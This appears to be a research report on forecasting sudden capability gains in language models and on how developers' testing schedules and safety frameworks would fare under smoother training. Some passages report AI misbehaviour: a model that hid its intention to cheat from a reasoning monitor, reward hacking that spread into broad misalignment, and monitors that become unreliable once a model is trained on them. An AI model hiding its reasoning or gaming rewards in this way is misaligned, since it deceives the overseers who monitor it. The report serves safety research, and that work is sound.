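*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's later scores from its earlier checkpoints. The method runs an expert's solution through the model and measures how well the model predicts each token, for example whether the expert's next token is among the five the model rates most likely. A model can often get better at predicting a solution's tokens before it can produce a solution itself, so these proxy metrics start to improve while its test score is still flat.

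Researchers fitted curves to proxy metrics from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error on ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and on one of the others their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from loss.

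Proxy metrics can also help across model sizes, though so far only for ranking. Patel and colleagues computed them on tiny models trained on 25 different datasets, using about 1/100,000 of the compute of a model with a billion weights. For more than 85% of dataset pairs, the metric correctly predicted which one would give the larger model the higher score.

Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on 144 published training runs. From the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted test scores for the rest. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the true future loss. The logistic curves' error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models.

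A low average error doesn't show that a method can forecast jumps. A method that completely missed a 50-point jump on one of the 66 tests but predicted the others perfectly would have an average error below 0.8 points. Neither group separately reports how well its method forecasts jumps.

### An attention pattern that gives early warning

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set out to predict when a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, called induction, would jump. The precursor was the attention head that focuses on the previous token, one of the two heads that induction uses. Earlier research had shown that this head forms before induction does.

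Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. A model counted as having the ability once its improvement in predicting repeated sequences passed a fixed threshold, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when previous-token attention reached a strength of 0.10.

Runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the ability earlier. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. It mostly detected the jump as it happened, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the ability appeared. The slight improvement in copying before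 the jump did not help forecast it, with a correlation of −0.03.

Howe used these runs to derive a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. An interval calibrated on 15 of the runs covered all 15 others.

The precursor improves on a forecast that uses only the earlier runs, but by less than one might expect from the correlation. Someone who knew the range of emergence times could have predicted step 6,525 for every run before training began and been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor cuts the largest error to about 150 steps, but it gives a forecast only after about 85% of the steps before emergence have passed.

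### Blind tests and false alarms

Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. Median lead times were again around 1,000 steps.

An alarm that always goes off would catch every jump, so Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability. Some were trained on text without repetition, and others had only one layer, which is too few for induction. None of these models set off the alarm in the original experiment or the two blind tests.

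Howe suspected that this result depended on the language. In the first language, previous-token attention was useful only for copying, so it never formed in models trained on text without repetition. Howe then built a language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one directly. The attention pattern formed in every model, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

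Howe addressed this by requiring two signals at the same evaluation: previous-token attention and some early improvement in copying. He specified this combined alarm before running the test. It never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did gain the ability, the alarms came in the same order as the gains, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, suitable alarms stayed silent in 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the runs are comparable, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

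Public models provide weaker support. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, previous-token attention formed before induction. In OLMo-2, previous-token attention was present after 1 billion training tokens, while induction first appeared at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. But the checkpoints are far apart and each configuration has only one run, so these models can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

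### Forecasters under a changed recipe

The fixed interval worked in the first two blind tests because those changes barely affected the pace of learning. When Howe halved the learning rate, the time between the alarm and the appearance of the ability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size (the number of examples per step) made it 2.35 times as long. In either case, a forecast that the ability would appear 975 steps after the alarm would have been more than 1,200 steps too early.

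The ratio between the step of the alarm and the step at which the ability emerged was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with one from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the new interval contained the emergence time in all five runs. However, it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 now gives an interval from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is 1,375 steps wide instead of 300, while emergence times in the original 30 runs spanned only 1,750 steps.

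Howe's grokking experiments included changes to the training objective. In ordinary runs on images of handwritten digits, the best forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalization. Howe then applied forecasters trained on ordinary runs to runs with an added contrastive loss or a fixed weight norm. The combined forecaster no longer gave advance warning, and neither did one that used only the weight norm. In ordinary runs, the network generalizes only after its norm has shrunk, so both forecasters had in effect learned to predict generalization only when the norm was small, but the altered runs generalized at norms where ordinary runs never did.

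A probe for the structure the network needs to learn still gave thousands of steps of warning, but in other experiments such probes produced false alarms on runs that only looked promising. Howe got the best result by combining the probe with a range of workable norms taken from earlier experiments rather than fitted to the ordinary runs. This kept a median warning of 12,400 steps on the altered runs. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and images. Another probe, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs because it was largely detecting Howe's intervention.

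These failures matter to anyone who changes the objective to make new abilities more predictable. Many interventions that shorten grokking act on the weight norm or the logits, which are also easy for a forecaster to track. A new objective could therefore make an ability arrive more gradually but also remove the signal that used to predict it. Rewarding the precursor directly could recreate the problem of the second language, since the attention pattern would then form whether or not the ability followed.

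A fair test of a new objective would require recalibrating the forecaster on runs that use that objective, including blocked runs, and then comparing forecast errors at the same lead time. Howe could do this because two-layer transformers take little compute to train. A developer who trains a large model once has no such collection of runs. Most abilities of concern also have no identified precursor.

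### A loss curve that changed slope

Even the smooth trend of the average loss can change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed such figures as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, which evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

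The loss formula gives no reason to expect this if compute grows at a steady rate. The part of the loss above ε then shrinks by about the same percentage each year, so the loss should fall by less each year. But the record plots loss against release date, not compute. The change of slope doesn't show that the formula failed, because OpenAI may have increased its compute faster or improved its methods.

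*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years of accumulated research at once when it solved the problem. The earlier figures fit this reading. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop equals three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate, so the loss must have fallen unevenly before 2026 as well.

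Any forecast depends heavily on whether the faster pace continues. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier one. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not specify which abilities will appear.

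Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

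## What would smoother training change for safety monitoring?

Besides forecasting a model's abilities, developers test it directly for dangerous ones. Many have published a safety framework that sets out which abilities worry the company, how it will test for them and how it will respond if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine company policies that address how often to test. The value of a more gradual rise in ability depends on how often developers test, because they get no warning from an intermediate level of ability unless someone measures it.

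### When developers test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. After later rounds of training, it checks whether the model has become materially more capable, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. It also sets alert thresholds that should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google sets no fixed interval for testing, in months or compute, but may test more often if rapid progress makes its safety buffer too small.

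Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate their effect.

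The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead has Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it also analyses that model separately. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

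In the European Union, the main document is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under working-group chairs Samwald, Bengio and Schaake. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code is optional because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

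Signatories run light, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify themselves, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update for a model if its abilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

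### A duty to forecast

The Code also requires signatories to forecast. They divide most of the risks they identify into tiers based on measurable abilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Participants at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce discussed combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

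A company could meet this duty with a very wide range of dates. But the Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin must account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

Such a margin can depend on gradual improvement, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its first policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer, meaning that tests should give warning well before a model's compute grew enough to make it dangerous. In a 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that no current technique could predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

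Two years on, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### How many tests fall within a rise

Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The average number of tests during a rise is then

tests = ln(width of the rise) / ln 4

If tests are run at every 4-fold increase in compute, an ability that rises over a 1.5-fold increase has a 71% chance of doing so entirely between tests. A rise spread over a 16-fold increase would be tested twice. These ranges are only illustrative, since nobody has measured in this way how much compute the rise of a dangerous ability spans.

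Reports follow the calendar, so their number also depends on how quickly effective compute grows. To explain what it means by doubling the pace of progress, Anthropic's current policy gives the example of growth by a factor of 9 a year, which would become a factor of 81. With a report every six months, the numbers would be:

| | 1.5-fold rise | 16-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the rise, one per fourfold increase | 0.29 | 2 |
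| Length of the rise at 9-fold annual growth | 2.2 months | 15 months |
| Six-monthly reports during the rise | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| Length of the rise at 81-fold annual growth | 1.1 months | 7.6 months |
| Six-monthly reports during the rise | 0.18 | 1.3 |

If AI progress doubles in speed, half as many reports appear while an ability is rising. So even if a training objective made abilities rise more gradually with compute, faster progress could leave the number of warnings unchanged.

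Testing a model only each time its training compute has grown fourfold works badly within a single training run. In an 80-day run at a constant rate of compute, the last three tests would fall on days 5, 20 and 80. If a capability rises over a 1.5-fold increase in compute and the rise ends on day 80, it begins around day 53. The fourfold rule would provide no test until the rise was over, while weekly testing would provide three or four. A developer can therefore also get more warning by testing more often, without changing the training objective.

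Frequent testing leaves less time for each round. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 one round finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their methods for bringing out the model's full ability. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, testing at every fourfold increase would take about three rounds, while testing at every 1.5-fold increase would take about 11.

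### What a tester gains from a wider rise

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the original concern. A model's loss improves predictably with scale, which encourages companies to build larger models, but its specific abilities, and the harms they make possible, are hard to predict. One example is GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which was 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion. There were no models between those sizes to show how gradual the rise was.

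More recent work focuses more on what happens inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of a growing gap between what models can do and how well researchers understand them, which may cause safety guarantees to fail unexpectedly. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) argues for monitoring models during training instead of only examining them afterwards, because developers could then intervene before a dangerous ability or tendency has fully formed. If these developed more slowly, developers would have more time to intervene.

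Smoother training would also make safety margins practical. Suppose that safeguards must be ready by the time a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 50% of attempts, and that its success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve against the logarithm of compute. If developers test at every fourfold increase in compute, they must set the alert no higher than the model's success rate at a quarter of the compute needed to reach 50%. Otherwise the model could go from below the alert to above 50% between two tests.

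For a 16-fold rise, that success rate is 10%, which is easy to measure. For a 1.5-fold rise, it is about three successes in ten million attempts, which no realistic test could detect. Even with the 16-fold rise, the model might already succeed 49% of the time when it is tested. A developer who needs months to prepare safeguards would have to set the alert at a lower success rate or test more often.

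Intermediate scores can also support a forecast. Suppose the scores during the 16-fold rise are 10% and then 50% on a test of 100 questions. Extending the S-curve by another fourfold increase predicts 90%. If each score is off by one standard error (3 and 5 points), the prediction can range from 82% to 95%. That is accurate enough to plan with, though it assumes that the ability follows such a curve and can reach 100%. The 1.5-fold rise would usually provide no intermediate scores.

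### A shorter delay can mean less warning

These benefits come from a slower rise, but most of the redesigned objectives in the grokking experiments shortened the delay before generalization. In the ridge-regression example, raising weight decay a hundredfold shortened the rise itself from about 26,000 steps to 260. Testing every 1,000 steps would give about 26 measurements during the slower rise, but only about a one-in-four chance of getting even one during the faster rise.

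Smoother training could also shorten the warning that a network's internal signals give before an ability appears. In Howe's small transformers, the alarm typically went off after 84% of the training steps needed to reach the ability. Nobody has checked whether the same holds in Truong's temperature experiment. If it does, cutting the time to generalize from 12,600 steps to 3,450 would cut the warning from about 2,000 steps to 550.

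A long delay before an ability appears is not necessarily safer, however. Behavioural tests find nothing during the delay, and a developer who doesn't know about the hidden progress can't use the extra time. The developer might even stop training and release the weights, and someone else could then continue training until the ability appeared. If the ability appeared sooner, the developer's own tests would be more likely to find it before release. The time to respond runs from the first usable signal until the ability becomes dangerous, so a new objective should be judged by its effect on that period.

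### Signals that stop working

A monitor that works under one objective can fail under another, as Howe's weight-norm forecaster did. The EU Code partly covers this. Signatories have to reassess their safety framework if they have reason to think a material change in how they develop models will make the risks unacceptable, and a new objective could well count as such a change. Signatories also describe the training method in their report on each model and explain how it differs from those of their other models. But neither provision specifically requires a company to recalibrate its internal monitors.

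Training directly on a warning signal can make the signal less reliable. After Chen and colleagues rewarded BERT for grammatical attention, that attention no longer indicated the same progress in grammar. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI strongly penalized a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

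This objection applies mainly to objectives that target a known part of a skill. Changing the softmax temperature or the weight norm doesn't directly reward any particular attention pattern. If an objective uses an internal signal, the developer can keep a second signal out of training and check whether the two still match.

### Gradual change without a trigger

If a model improves a little with each update, the developer may never see a clear moment to act, whereas a sudden jump attracts attention. Suppose each update raises effective compute by 30% and a fourfold increase triggers a full assessment. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, no update triggers an assessment. If the developer compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the sixth update does, because 1.3⁶ is about 4.8. Google's current framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy both compare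 against the last assessed version, which protects against slow drift as long as the measurements are good.

Deciding what to do is harder when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of its thresholds at the time. But it added that this level of automation was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment relied on more subjective judgment than it would have liked. When capabilities rise gradually, developers get more readings, but more of them fall in this uncertain range.

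Anthropic's response shows that a developer can take extra precautions once it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. When Anthropic released the previous version, Opus 4.5, it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable.

For the public, new abilities would still arrive in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. If each model uses four times the compute of the last, even the rise spread over a 16-fold increase in compute could look like 10%, 50% and 90% in three successive models. Companies can soften these jumps under any training objective by staging access. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving access to vetted users first and expanding it gradually as evidence from real use comes in. At a taskforce meeting in July, the EU's AI Office discussed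 how such evidence could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

Monitoring also has to cover what a model tends to do, which can change abruptly even if its abilities hardly change. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) fine-tuned language models on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. The models then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Some runs trained only a very small set of added weights, which made the internal changes easier to follow. These weights changed abruptly during training, with a corresponding change in the model's behaviour.

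In follow-up work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training objective to discourage the model from changing its answers outside the subject of the harmful data. The model then learned to give bad advice on that subject without becoming broadly misaligned. But the broadly misaligned solution was more stable and fit the training data more efficiently, which helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning produces it. This is good evidence that regularization can determine whether an unwanted behaviour spreads. It doesn't show that regularization can make the behaviour emerge more gradually, and developers can only use this penalty if they know which subject the harmful data concern.

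Reinforcement learning can produce a similar change. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat to get the reward. Its scores on a range of misalignment tests rose sharply at the point when it learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misalignment, even though it still learned to cheat. This intervention changed the prompt but not the reward.

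In both cases, researchers prevented the broad change instead of slowing it down. Prevention is better for a behaviour nobody wants at any level. A gradual rise would help mainly with behaviours the developer has not anticipated, and only if the developer's tests are broad enough to detect them.

### What developers would gain and lose

A developer whose models improved more predictably could plan its safeguards and releases better. It could also give the EU narrower estimates of when its models will reach the next risk tier, and it would need fewer rounds of testing to observe each rise in capability. If the new objective also made training faster or more stable, the developer would have a commercial reason to adopt it, regardless of any safety benefit.

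Some of the new training objectives that researchers have tried in language models barely affected performance, while others clearly harmed it. A large developer that switched objectives would also have to choose training settings again and refit the scaling laws it uses to plan expensive runs. Its earlier models would be a less reliable guide to the next one, so forecasts could get worse before they got better. In reinforcement learning, partial credit adds the risk that a model learns to collect points without finishing the task.

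Developers also have a less obvious reason to avoid smoother training. If an ability rises gradually, the developer will see an alert at a lower level and may have to pay for safeguards or restrict access earlier. If it rises suddenly, the developer can keep selling models without those restrictions until just before the jump. Much of the benefit of earlier caution would go to the public, although the developer would bear the cost.

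Competition makes this worse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next capability level. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. The same reasoning would apply to a training objective that improved safety but made models less capable.

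Companies sometimes accept such drawbacks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In October, the company had announced plans for a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Slowing development gives testers more calendar time during every rise, whether or not the ability has a known precursor. Cutting annual growth from 81-fold to 9-fold, which halves the rate on a logarithmic scale, would double the length of both rises in the table. At 81-fold growth, a new objective would have to widen the 1.5-fold rise to 2.25-fold to double its length.
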